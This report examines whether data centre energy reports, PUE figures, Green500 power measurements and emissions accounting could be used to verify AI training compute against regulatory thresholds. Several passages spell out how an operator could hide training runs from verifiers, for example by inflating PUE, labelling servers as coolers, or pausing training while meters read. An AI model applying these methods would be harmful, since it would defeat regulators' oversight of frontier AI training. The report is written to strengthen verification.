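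Grid operators also need to know about large data centers, because a sudden change in their demand can destabilize the grid. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power within seconds of a fault on a transmission line, and the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand. Two years later, PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, proposed a registry of large loads. Aton (2026) reported in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* that PJM planned to cut power to some of these loads during shortages. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has since approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to the registry.

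A second rule is awaiting FERC approval. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, proposed it for computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. This rule is the most likely of the American rules to eventually produce detailed power data, because grid stability problems unfold over seconds and can't be studied with yearly totals.

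The 50 MW cutoff makes sense for grid stability but is too high for a list of potential training sites. A 49 MW data center full of H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run, which needs 84 GWh, in about 71 days, and could train a model at the European threshold in a week. The registry would cover the largest clusters, where developers train most frontier models, but a developer could avoid it with little sacrifice by keeping a data center below 50 MW.

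### Matching a model to a building

The AI Act has a model's provider record both training compute and energy consumption in the model's technical documentation. Under Annex XI, a provider that does not know the energy consumption may base the figure on the computational resources used. This exception is understandable, because a company that rents chips may never see an electricity bill. But an energy figure derived this way cannot be used to check the reported compute, because a provider that understates compute will also produce a matching, understated energy figure.

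To catch this, an authority would need to compare the provider's energy figure with one from the data center. In the EU, the Commission receives both. Its AI Office can request a provider's documentation, and its energy department runs the database of data center reports. But operators submitted those reports for an energy efficiency scheme and under a promise of confidentiality, so the AI Office probably could not use them to investigate a tenant without a new legal basis.

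Even with full access, the AI Office would learn very little. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 GWh of IT energy at 1 kW per chip. If that training had taken place at a 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.2, it would account for only 4% of the roughly 730 GWh that the site's IT equipment would use in a year. A provider that declared 15 GWh instead of 31 would not contradict the facility's report, because the other 16 GWh could have gone to almost any other workload. Comparing the two figures can expose only a provider that declares more energy than the site used, which a provider trying to stay under a threshold has no reason to do.

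The reports also come late. Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission of a model that meets the threshold, but if a provider trained such a model in January 2026, the data center's report for that year would not be due until May 15, 2027, sixteen months later. A run that continued over New Year would be split between two reports. Most of the world's data centers are outside the EU, so the site might not file a European report at all.

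No American authority could make even this weak comparison, because the state laws in California and New York do not require developers to report the energy used in training, and EIA could not share a site's answers with the officials who enforce those laws.

### Separating training from inference

In *Information is Power* (June 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls on Congress to make data center reporting to EIA mandatory. Operators would break down their electricity use into IT equipment, cooling and power delivery, and report AI training separately from inference, the running of finished models for users. The proposal would bring energy reports closer to what a verifier needs, but ARI's main concern is that researchers lack good data. For instance, published estimates of the energy used by a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending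 on the method.

A separate figure for training would make the comparison in the Llama example much more useful. If the site reported 40 GWh of training energy and its only tenant declared one model that took 15 GWh, the tenant would have to account for the other 25 GWh. But the operator would still decide what to count as training. The boundary is blurry even for an honest operator, because developers now use models to generate a lot of the text they train on. Generating that text is inference, but much of it counts toward a model's training compute under the European Commission's guidelines. A landlord that rents out space would also have to ask its tenants for the breakdown, and would have no easy way to check their answers.

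The industry has resisted much milder requirements. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, calls it premature and potentially harmful to set performance standards for data centers now. It warns of market distortions and also wants changes to the existing European reporting rules. Its case against early standards has some force, since regulators have only a few years of patchy data to base them on, but that is hardly a reason to collect less data.

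Cost is a weak objection to reporting annual energy totals. EIA estimates that its survey would take respondents 12,200 hours in total, at a cost of about $1.16 million, or roughly $830 per data center. By comparison, even a 1 MW site that runs all year will usually spend several hundred thousand dollars on electricity. Separating the energy used for training from the energy used for inference would cost more, especially for landlords, but large AI developers already track which jobs run on their chips because the chips are expensive.

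The objection about secrecy is more serious, because energy figures can reveal a site's computing capacity, which would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services as much as a verifier. That is a reason not to publish each site's figures, but a verifier can use them without publication. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps most of what states tell it about their nuclear facilities confidential and still uses it to check their declarations. The American statistics law instead protects companies by forbidding regulators to use the data at all.

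## How has power usage effectiveness been misreported?

Operators that misreported power usage effectiveness (PUE) have mostly understated it. PUE is the ratio of a data center's total energy use to the energy its IT equipment uses, and a low figure helps operators sell data center space and satisfy regulators. An operator that wanted to hide computation would need to overstate PUE instead, but the industry wrote most of its measurement rules to prevent understatement.

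### From engineering tool to sales figure

Engineers Christian Belady and Chris Malone proposed PUE in 2006, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Is PUE too long in the tooth?*. The Green Grid, an industry association whose early members included AMD, Dell and IBM, described it in a paper in February 2007. The ratio needs only two readings, and an engineer who tracks it at one site can see whether better fans or a warmer room have cut the overhead.

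The 2007 paper also presented PUE as a way to compare data centers. Green Grid members later backed away from this. Vic Smith of Dell told an online conference that PUE is "not meant to be used as a comparison between data centres", Silicon UK reported. But companies were already using it that way. PUE suits press releases because it is a single number that anyone can understand and, as a ratio, does not reveal how much energy a site uses.

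Complaints of cheating started almost at once. In 2008, Ken Brill, who ran the Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification company, told an online seminar that "there is a lot of competitive manipulation and gaming going on". He had heard companies mention a PUE of 0.8, which is impossible because IT equipment cannot use more energy than the whole site. According to the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, Brill also said that executives were asking their managers why competitors had better figures. Brill had a reason to criticize PUE, since Uptime was promoting rival efficiency metrics that had attracted less interest.

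Mike Manos of the data center landlord Digital Realty wanted to keep PUE but was just as suspicious of the published figures. Data Center Knowledge's *PUE and Marketing Mischief* (2009) describes a tender Manos had seen in which a regional government demanded a PUE of 1.2 or lower, which only a handful of data centers in the world could meet at the time.

That tender was an early sign that PUE would become a legal limit. A government that wants efficient data centers needs a number to write into a contract or a law, and operators already knew how to report PUE. Germany and China have since set PUE limits. European operators also pledged in 2021 that new data centers would reach a PUE of 1.3 in cool climates and 1.4 in warm ones by 2025.

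### Where and when to read the meters

The Green Grid responded to the complaints by working on measurement rules with the US Environmental Protection Agency, the engineering society ASHRAE and others. The Data Center Metrics Task Force's *Recommendations for Measuring and Reporting Overall Data Center Efficiency* (2011) define four categories of PUE. Trellis, a sustainability news site, linked the categories to criticism that companies were manipulating PUE for greenwashing.

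| Category | Where the operator reads IT energy | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Output of the uninterruptible power supply (the battery backup) | Peak power only |
| 1 | Output of the uninterruptible power supply | 12 months |
| 2 | Output of the power distribution units | 12 months |
| 3 | The socket where each server or other device plugs in | 12 months |

A meter at the battery backup (category 1) counts the losses between it and the servers as IT energy, while a meter at the socket (category 3) excludes them. The same site therefore reports a higher PUE in category 3 than in category 1, which makes operators that measure more carefully look less efficient. The task force warned against comparing sites without allowing for differences such as climate and reliability.

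The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) made PUE an international standard, ISO/IEC 30134-2, in 2016. The second edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) has three categories, none of which corresponds to the peak-power snapshot. It gives separate names to figures that operators had passed off as PUE: "interim PUE" for a period of less than a year, "partial PUE" for part of a site, and "designed PUE" for a forecast. It also changes how operators measure on-site generation and adds a requirement for when they cannot measure some of the energy as specified.

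The standard sets no limits or targets for PUE, but in its summary of the new edition, ISO (2026) promotes the standard as making facilities easier to compare "across organizations", the use that Smith had warned against. Operators that only want a PUE figure for marketing do not have to follow the standard.

### One site with eight values

Suppose a data center uses 100 GWh in a year. Its IT equipment uses 80 GWh, measured at the socket, while cooling uses 13 and lighting and offices use 2. The other 5 GWh are lost in the power supply, including 2 between the battery backup and the servers. The PUE is 100/80, or 1.25, but the operator can report several lower figures.

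| What the operator does | Calculation | Reported PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Measures everything for a year, at the socket | 100 ÷ 80 GWh | 1.25 |
| Reads the meters on one cold day | 248 ÷ 219 MWh | 1.13 |
| Reads IT energy at the battery backup | 100 ÷ 82 GWh | 1.22 |
| Leaves out lighting, offices and 1 GWh of transformer losses | 97 ÷ 80 GWh | 1.21 |
| Publishes the designers' forecast for a full building | 184 ÷ 160 GWh | 1.15 |
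| Makes the servers' own fans do more of the cooling | 101 ÷ 83 GWh | 1.22 |
| Subtracts 15 GWh of heat sold to a heating network | 85 ÷ 80 GWh | 1.06 |
| Ignores 12 GWh from its own solar panels | 88 ÷ 80 GWh | 1.10 |

The cold-day figure is low because outside air does most of the cooling. In this example, cooling uses 10 MWh that day, compared with an average of 36. Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud* stresses that the company measures PUE all year and across all its data centers, "not just during cooler seasons". It reports an average of 1.10 and adds that narrower boundaries would let Google claim 1.06. The page is partly an advertisement, but it gives a rare measure of how much the choice of boundary matters at real sites. The narrower boundaries would cut the apparent overhead by 40%, from 0.10 to 0.06.

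Design forecasts usually assume a full building. The example site was designed for 160 GWh of IT energy and 24 GWh of overhead. It is half full, but its overhead is still 20 GWh because transformers, pumps and lights use much of their energy regardless of how many servers are running. New sites are often partly full for a year or two, which is probably why the German act gives them two years to reach a PUE of 1.2 and why the European operators' pledge covers only data centers at full capacity.

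Server fans are a harder problem because no standard metering point separates them from the processors. If an operator lets the room get warmer, the cooling plant uses less energy, but the fans inside the servers speed up and draw more power through the server's plug. In the example, the cooling plant saves 2 GWh and the fans use 3 GWh more, so the site's total consumption rises by 1 GWh while its PUE improves from 1.25 to 1.22. The task force's definitions list cooling inside the chassis as infrastructure, but even a category 3 meter counts it as IT energy. Meters in categories 1 and 2 can also count fans mounted on the racks. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Is Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) In Data Centers?* points out that losses in each server's internal power supply count as IT energy too.

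Heat reuse is the likeliest route to an impossible figure. Selling waste heat to a district heating network is worthwhile, but the data center has still used the electricity. If the example site subtracted 36 GWh of heat, it would arrive at exactly the 0.8 that Brill had heard about. The Green Grid dealt with this by creating a separate metric, energy reuse effectiveness (ERE), which is allowed to fall below 1:

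ERE = (total energy − reused energy) ÷ IT energy

With 15 GWh of reused heat, the site would report a PUE of 1.25 and an ERE of 1.06. The ISO/IEC series instead uses an energy reuse factor, the share of total energy that a site reuses, which would be 0.15 here. The EU average is 0.02, according to a factsheet from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and police databases. Reused heat can therefore distort the PUE of individual sites but hardly affects the average.

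Under the task force's rule, operators count on-site solar and wind power the same way they count grid electricity, so installing solar panels doesn't change the PUE.

### How saving energy can worsen PUE

PUE can mislead even when an operator measures it perfectly, because it can rise when a site saves energy. Suppose the operator of the example site finds that a fifth of its IT energy goes to idle servers and switches them off. IT energy falls from 80 to 64 GWh. Cooling falls by 2 GWh, but the rest of the overhead stays the same. The site now uses 82 GWh instead of 100, and its PUE rises from 1.25 to 1.28. If the site were subject to China's target of 1.25, the savings would make it miss a target it had previously met.

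Replacing old servers with more efficient ones can have the same effect. A manager whose bonus or permit depends on PUE has a reason to leave idle machines running, and the Brookhaven measurements showed that an idle AI server still draws a lot of power.

Operators can also lower PUE by cooling with evaporating water, which takes much less electricity than running chillers. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which compares the largest data center companies, notes that using water on site often leads to a lower PUE. The lower figure is real, but it doesn't necessarily mean the site is better run than one that cools without evaporating water.

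### Gaming, mistakes and differences of method

It is hard to prove that an operator has gamed its PUE, because the rules allow some of these choices and many early claims predate the rules. Brill's remarks, as reported, name no company. The French hosting company OVH has claimed a PUE of 1.09 for its data centers in Europe and North America, and in 2023 it reported a company-wide twelve-month figure of 1.29. Despite the large gap, both figures could be accurate if they cover different sites, periods or boundaries.

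The European database offers better evidence of how often reported figures are wrong. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, flagged 94 PUE entries, about one in seven, from the first round of reports as potentially unreliable. Many were blank or unrealistically high. About seven data centers reported more energy for their IT equipment than for the whole site, which would mean a PUE below 1.

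Most of this misreporting looks like carelessness, since an operator trying to impress customers would not report an absurdly high PUE. Possible causes include typing errors and confusion over units, according to the assessment. A few of the strange values may be right, because a data center that opened late in the year could have run its cooling and charged its batteries with hardly any servers installed.

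The assessment recommends reviewing any PUE below 1.05 or above 2.50. This would catch gross errors, but it would also flag some operators that report honestly. For example, the Research Institutes of Sweden reported a PUE below 1.02 for a project in northern Sweden. The check would not catch an operator that changed 1.2 to 1.3, because both values are ordinary.

Operators can also avoid scrutiny by leaving figures out. Uptime Institute (2025) found that 27% of the facilities that reported in the Netherlands, with 48% of the reported floor space, omitted total energy, IT energy or both, so their PUE could not be calculated. Landlords sometimes have a good reason, because their tenants own the servers and the data. The problem has continued, and Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that worries about confidentiality compromised the second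 round of reporting.

Legal limits on PUE give operators more reason to misreport it, although Germany has little enforcement history because its first limit for existing sites is not yet in force. Consider a German site that uses 100 GWh a year and needs to lower its true PUE of 1.35 to 1.3. It could cheat by relabeling just under 3 GWh of pump and fan energy as IT energy. If the authorities accepted either metering point, it could also measure IT energy at the battery backup instead of the socket. The 2 GWh lost between the two points would then count as IT energy, lowering the site's PUE to 1.31 without any false readings.

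Even the industry's benchmark relies on what operators choose to report. Uptime Institute's annual survey asks each operator for the PUE of its largest data center, according to *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (2025). The 2026 average was 1.52, but it fell to 1.36 when Uptime gave larger facilities proportionally more weight, according to *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). The EU average on eu-LISA's factsheet is also 1.36. New, large facilities routinely report 1.3 or less, so a verifier that used 1.52 for a modern AI site would underestimate its IT energy.

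### What a false PUE could hide

A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 GWh in a year. If its true PUE is 1.2, then 730 GWh reach the IT equipment. If the operator reports 1.3, a verifier that divides the site's total energy use by the reported PUE gets 674 GWh. The missing 56 GWh are enough for about 8 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation, or eight training runs at the European threshold. At a 1 GW site, an operator that misreported PUE in the same way could hide about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times the American threshold.

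Yet the false figure lowers the estimate of the site's computation by only about 8%, far less than the uncertainty about utilisation.

To hide the 56 GWh, the operator would have to report a steady 6.4 MW of server power as overhead, which is roughly the draw of 6,400 H100s and their share of the servers. Under the task force's rules, when cooling equipment runs on the same protected supply as the servers, the operator must meter it separately and subtract it from the IT reading. This prevents operators from lowering their PUE by counting cooling as IT energy. But an operator could abuse the rule by labeling a row of servers as coolers and subtracting their energy too, and someone would have to trace the cables to find out.

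Most of the familiar distortions also work in reverse.

| Choice | To look efficient | To hide computation |
|---|---|---|
| When to measure | On a cold day | On a hot day |
| Where to read IT energy | At the battery backup | At the socket |
| What to count as part of the site | As little as possible | Neighboring offices and workshops too |
| Which stage of the site's life to use | The forecast for a full building | The first year, when it was half empty |
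| How to count fans | As IT equipment | As cooling |

An operator that wanted a high PUE could make several of these choices without breaking any rules, and would look unusually conscientious. Reading IT energy at the socket is the most accurate method available, and Google presents counting every source of overhead as good practice. If 2% of the electricity at the 100 MW site were lost between the battery backup and the servers, moving the IT reading to the socket would lower reported IT energy by 17.5 GWh a year, equivalent to about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This would not hide any computation, because the energy was lost as heat. But a verifier comparing two years of reports would have to know that the meter had moved.

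An honest operator could also come under suspicion if its PUE and its electricity bill covered different things. Suppose a 100 MW site has the same two PUE figures as Google, 1.10 by the broad definition and 1.06 by the narrow one, and reports the narrow figure. A verifier that divided all the electricity billed for a year by 1.06 would overestimate IT energy by 30 GWh and might suspect the operator of hiding 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

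Purchased cooling causes the opposite error. The task force's rules convert other forms of energy to an electricity equivalent before adding them up, and each kilowatt-hour of chilled water from a district network counts as 0.31 kWh of electricity. A site might use 80 GWh for IT and 10 GWh for electrical overhead, and also buy 32 GWh of chilled water. Its weighted total is about 100 GWh and its PUE is 1.25, but its electricity meter shows 90 GWh. Dividing 90 by 1.25 gives 72 GWh of IT energy, which is 10% too low, even though the operator followed the rules.

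Marketing claims and legal limits on PUE make it somewhat harder for an operator to report a falsely high figure. The operator may already have promised a low PUE to its customers, its investors or the authority that approved the building, and a verifier could ask why the figures differ. But the false PUE of 1.3 in the example is below the weighted industry average and would satisfy many current limits, so it might never attract attention.

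A cautious verifier could ignore the reported PUE and assume a value of 1.0, treating all the electricity as IT energy. The operator would then gain nothing by exaggerating its overhead. At the 100 MW site, however, this would overstate IT energy by 146 GWh, equivalent to two training runs at the American threshold.

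## How was the Green500 ranking of supercomputers gamed?

Supercomputer centers gamed the Green500 mainly by choosing when to measure their power. The ranking divides a machine's speed over a whole benchmark run by its average power, but until late 2015 the rules let participants measure power for as little as a fifth of the run. Some picked a stretch when power was low. On one machine, this could have raised the score by almost 24%, even with accurate power readings.

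The Green500 is the closest precedent for a public standard that ties computation to measured electricity. Since 2007 it has ranked the energy efficiency of the machines on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

### The benchmark and the ratio

Every participant runs High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a very large set of linear equations. The number of operations depends almost entirely on the number of equations, N:

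operations ≈ ⅔ × N³

Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green 500*, describe two submissions from Kuma, a cluster in Lausanne that used 320 H100s for the benchmark. They set the problem size, N, to 1,943,040, which takes about 4.9 × 10^18 operations. One run took just under seven minutes at 11.95 × 10^15 FLOP/s and drew an average of 274 kW. Dividing speed by power gives 43.6 billion FLOP/s per watt, or 43.6 billion operations per joule.

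Measuring power is harder than measuring speed, because a large machine may draw megawatts through many cables and share some of them with other equipment. The Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Working Group (EE HPC WG) therefore defined three levels of measurement. The table gives the rules in force in 2014. They apply to the "core phase", when the machine is solving the equations.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
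|---|---|---|---|
| When to measure | A fifth of the core phase (at least one minute), avoiding its first and last tenths | The full run, as at least ten averages | The full run, continuously |
| Share of servers | 1/64, or 2 kW if that is more | 1/8, or 10 kW if that is more | All |
| Network, storage and other equipment | Left out | Measured or estimated | Measured |

*Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (Scogland, Azose and colleagues, 2015) reports that 233 of the 267 submissions to the November 2014 Green500 list used derived power figures instead of measurements. Another 28 used Level 1 measurements, and only six used a higher level.

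### Choosing the time window

Level 1 worked well enough when a machine's power stayed nearly flat during the run, as it did on older machines without graphics chips (GPUs). But HPL eliminates equations as it runs, so the remaining problem shrinks. By the time a machine has done 90% of the operations, fewer than half of the equations are left. GPUs then have too little work to stay busy, and their power falls. Ilsche's *hpl phases*, a collection of power traces, includes a seven-minute run on a 34-server GPU system in which power dropped sharply at the end.

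Suppose a machine runs HPL for 100 minutes at an average of 500 × 10^12 FLOP/s. It draws 100 kW for the first 50 minutes, and then its power falls steadily to 50 kW.

| Minutes measured | Average power | Billion FLOP/s per watt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 (everything) | 87.5 kW | 5.71 | None |
| 10–30 | 100 kW | 5.00 | −12.5% |
| 70–90 | 70 kW | 7.14 | +25% |

The old rules allowed all three windows. The late one gives the best score because speed is measured over the whole run, while power is measured only when the machine draws the least. The machine also computes more slowly near the end, so a center that measured both over the same 20 minutes would probably gain nothing.

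Scogland and colleagues compared time windows on four real machines. Colosse and Sequoia used ordinary processors, while Piz Daint and L-CSC also had GPUs.

| Machine | Length of run | Average power, core phase | First fifth | Last fifth | Effect on score of using the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosse | 7 hours | 398.7 kW | 398.1 kW | 398.2 kW | +0.1% |
| Sequoia | 28 hours | 11,503 kW | 11,629 kW | 11,244 kW | +2% |
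| Piz Daint | 1.5 hours | 833.4 kW | 873.8 kW | 698.4 kW | +19% |
| L-CSC | 1.5 hours | 59.1 kW | 63.9 kW | 46.8 kW | +26% |

Level 1 excluded the final tenth of the core phase, so no center could have submitted exactly the last fifth. But according to the study, the best permitted window would still have improved L-CSC's score by 23.9%.

At least one center used the trick. In November 2013, the center running Japan's TSUBAME-KFC cut the machine's measured power by 10.9% by choosing an "optimal" interval, which raised its score by about 12%. Rohr, Nešković and Lindenstruth (2018), in *The L-CSC cluster*, allege that the machines ranked first, second, third and fifth in June 2015 were all measured only during a period of low power. They were not neutral, since they had helped build L-CSC, which ranked fourth. But they also estimated that measuring only such a period could overstate L-CSC's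 efficiency by up to 30%, which was about the leader's advantage over it, so the choice of period could have decided first place.

A center could also have lowered its power reading on purpose by running its chips slowly during the fifth of the run that was measured and fast for the rest. The rules allowed machines to change their chips' voltage and clock speed during a run, because this can save energy.

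### Choosing the servers

Level 1 also let a center measure 1/64 of its servers and multiply. Scogland and colleagues measured individual servers or their GPUs on six large systems and found that power varied by 1.5% to 2.8% (the standard deviation as a share of the average). From this they worked out how many servers a center should measure:

n = (1.96 × v ÷ e)²

Here v is the variation between servers, e is the largest acceptable error, and 1.96 is the factor for 95% confidence. If v is 3% and e is 1.5%, the sample needs 16 servers, almost regardless of the machine's size. Measuring a fixed share of the servers is therefore a poor rule. If the variation is 2%, measuring 1/64 of the servers means measuring four in a 210-server machine, with a margin of error of 3.2%, and 292 in an 18,688-server machine, with a margin of 0.2%.

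These margins only hold if the center picks servers at random. Chips of the same model need slightly different voltages, and those with lower voltages tend to draw less power. Software can read the voltage assigned to each chip, so a center can use it to pick favorable servers. If the servers' power follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, the four of 210 that draw the least would average about 5% below the mean. Measuring a tenth of the machine would still leave an advantage of 3.5%, so requiring a larger sample does little to reduce what a center can gain by choosing its servers.

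The study's summary puts the effect of small samples at 10–15%, far more than random sampling would produce with this much variation. Fans may explain part of the difference. On L-CSC, their power draw varied with temperature and load by more than 100 W per server, about a tenth of the server's power. A center could have improved its score by keeping the measured servers cooler than the rest.

L-CSC won the November 2014 ranking with power readings from two of its 56 available servers, because the center had only one sufficiently accurate meter. Rohr and colleagues had tested seven servers individually and chosen two of middling efficiency. They also measured the whole run and included the network's power use, neither of which Level 1 required. They estimated the remaining error at under 1%, which is plausible, but readers of the list had to trust that they hadn't picked the two most efficient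 servers.

The equipment that Level 1 left out also affected the score, much as the choice of boundary affects PUE. *Re-Visiting Power Measurement for the Green500* (Scogland, 2014) gives results for SuperMUC, a German machine, at all three levels. Its score fell 16%, from 1,055 million FLOP/s per watt at Level 1 to 887 at Level 3, when the measurement included the network, storage, cooling and power distribution.

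### The revised rules

Version 2.0 of EE HPC WG's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* requires power measurements at every level to cover the entire core phase, the period used to calculate speed. Speed and power are therefore now measured over the same period. Each power reading may cover at most a tenth of the core phase, or 42 seconds of a seven-minute run, so shorter runs need more frequent readings.

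At Level 1, a center can measure the whole machine, at least 40 kW of it, or a portion equal to the largest of a tenth of the machine, 15 servers and 2 kW. It must choose the servers at random and may not screen for efficient ones or swap better parts into them. It must also include the network. If it can't measure the network's power, it must use the maximum rated power of the network components, which worsens its score.

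The 40 kW option makes the rules looser for the largest machines. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, draws 29.7 MW, and 40 kW is about 1/740 of that, compared with the 1/64 that the old rules required. That is enough if the servers are chosen at random, but a center could easily fill so small a sample with favorable servers. The ban on doing so is also difficult to enforce, because no one can tell from a list of measured servers how the center chose them.

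### What later lists show

There is little direct evidence of how much the revision improved accuracy. Participants still have legitimate ways to raise their scores. For example, Richart and colleagues ran Kuma twice for the November 2025 lists, once at full power for the TOP500 and once with each GPU limited to 450 W for the Green500.

| Power limit per GPU | Speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | Average power | Billion FLOP/s per watt |
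|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 12.31 | 291.9 kW | 42.2 |
| 450 W | 10.99 | 207.4 kW | 53.0 |

The limit made Kuma 11% slower but 26% more efficient, a bigger gain than L-CSC could have made by choosing its window. Kuma's entry in the June 2026 ranking (TOP500, 2026) lists the speed and power from the run without the limit but the efficiency from the run with it. Dividing the listed speed by the listed power therefore gives an efficiency of 42, not the official 53.

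The ranking also favors the smaller of two machines with the same technology, because efficiency tends to fall slightly with size, according to TOP500's (2026) commentary on the same list. The leader, KAIROS in Toulouse, draws 46 kW and scores 73.3 billion FLOP/s per watt. JUPITER in Germany, which has the same type of chip, draws 15.8 MW and scores 63.3. But size probably explains only part of the difference, because dividing KAIROS's listed speed by its listed power gives only about 66. The rest of its lead seems to come from a separate run tuned for efficiency, like Kuma's.

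Many operators still do not report power. In the June 2026 TOP500 data from Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), the power field is blank for five of the 20 fastest machines. Three of the five belong to the cloud companies Microsoft, Core42 and NHN Cloud and use Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 chips. These three are among the listed machines most similar to commercial AI clusters.

### How verifying AI training differs

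With HPL, the number of operations follows from the number of equations, and the program checks its own solution, so a machine that skipped much of the work would get a wrong answer. Only the power is uncertain. A verifier of AI training, by contrast, can meter the energy but has to infer the number of operations, often without knowing what the chips were running.

Green500 scores can't provide the missing rate for converting energy into training compute, because the HPL benchmark behind them uses 64-bit numbers and AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. KAIROS's score corresponds to 2.6 × 10^17 operations per kilowatt-hour, less than a quarter of the 1.2 × 10^18 that an ordinary H100 data center achieves in training, even when the energy for cooling and other overheads is counted.

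A verifier could instead ask the operator to run a training benchmark at its own site. But an operator hiding computation would try to look inefficient, so that each kilowatt-hour appeared to represent fewer operations. It could run the benchmark at full power and then train with a power limit. If the limit improved training efficiency as much as it improved Kuma's HPL score, the verifier would underestimate the computation by about 20%.

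The Green500's participants were also fairly open about their power measurements. The study of time windows used power traces that the Green500 had published, and TSUBAME-KFC's builders described their measurements at a conference. They had little to lose, since the rules allowed what they did and only prestige was at stake. An operator hiding a training run would be breaking a law or a treaty and would have strong reason to keep its power traces secret.

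An operator could also pause training while the meter was running if a verifier measured power only at agreed times. The H100 server at Brookhaven drew 77% less power when idle than in training, so a reading taken during a pause would understate training power by far more than any choice of measurement window did on the Green500. A permanent meter that records total energy would prevent this, because it would also count the energy used after training resumed.

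## Why do companies' reported data center emissions differ from their physical emissions?

Companies' reported data center emissions differ from their physical emissions because accounting rules let a company count the electricity it has paid for instead of the electricity that reaches its servers. Meta's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* (2025) lists 5,967,348 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions from the electricity the company bought in 2024 when calculated from the power plants on its local grids, but 1,358 tonnes when calculated from its contracts.

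A company's reported and physical emissions both start from the same electricity use. They differ because the company, after measuring that electricity, decides which power plants to attribute it to. Similarly, if a compute rule relied on metering, someone would have to decide how much of a site's measured energy went into training.

### Two ways to count the same electricity

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a set of accounting standards created by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The standards sort emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is mainly emissions from fuel the company burns itself, for example in backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from many other sources, including its suppliers and products.

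Since 2015, the guidance has required companies to calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, as GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where a company operates. The market-based method uses the emissions of the power plants the company has chosen to buy from. The usual proof of purchase is a certificate. A wind farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell the certificate with the electricity or separately ("unbundled"). The certificate's final buyer can then claim that megawatt-hour as its own.

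Suppose a data center uses 100 GWh in a year on a grid that emits 0.325 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and its owner buys wind certificates for the full amount.

| | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 100,000 MWh | 100,000 MWh |
| Wind certificates counted | None | 100,000 MWh |
| Emissions per MWh | 0.325 tonnes | 0 |
| Reported emissions | 32,500 tonnes | 0 |

If the wind farm was already running, the purchase only changes which customer can claim the wind power. The data center and every power plant run as they did before.

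The location-based figure is also an estimate. Power from many plants mixes on the grid, so no meter can show which plant supplied a particular building. The figure also uses the grid's average emissions rate, which is a poor measure of the emissions a new data center adds, because the plants that increase their output to supply it often burn gas or coal. But the location-based figure does depend on where a company uses electricity, so it is closer to physical emissions than the market-based figure.

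### What the technology companies report

The latest figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, are in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, and those for Microsoft are in its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026*. Both sets of figures cover the whole company, but data centers use most of the electricity.

| Company | Period | Location-based Scope 2 (million tonnes) | Market-based Scope 2 (million tonnes) |
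|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 |

Market-based emissions don't show how much electricity a company uses. At the example's rate of 0.325 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which is Microsoft's worldwide location-based average, Meta's location-based emissions correspond to about 18,000 GWh. Its market-based emissions correspond to about 4 GWh, less than the roughly 31 GWh used to train Llama 3.1 405B alone.

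In 2024, the Guardian compared location-based emissions with the official figures for data centers owned by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta. From 2020 to 2022, the location-based emissions were 662% higher, according to TechInformed's *Data centre emissions over 660% more than Meta, Microsoft, Google and Apple*. The Guardian left out Amazon because its business model makes data center emissions hard to isolate. The guidance requires both figures, so the companies had not necessarily hidden anything, but they could choose which to headline. In 2025, Google announced a 12% fall in data center energy emissions, and Computer Weekly quoted a campaigner who objected that the figure was market-based.

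Microsoft's market-based emissions rose more than tenfold in one year, from 0.26 to 2.71 million tonnes, while its location-based emissions rose 21%. Most of the market-based increase came from a change in what Microsoft counted, because it stopped using unbundled certificates that did not lead to new generation. It did so to "prioritize investments that bring net new power to grids", according to ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals*. In the same year, the share of its electricity that Microsoft describes as "direct" renewable rose from 78% to 100%.

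Alphabet reports both 100% renewable electricity and nearly 3 million tonnes of market-based emissions. It calculates the percentage by adding up renewable power from its contracts, its on-site generation and the existing supply on local grids, then dividing by its worldwide consumption for the year. A surplus in one region can therefore offset a shortage in another. Asia-Pacific accounts for two-thirds of Alphabet's market-based emissions. The carbon-free share of Google's electricity there, which Google calculates hour by hour, was only 13%, according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon also counts renewable power already on the grid, along with the output of its own projects, in its renewable share.

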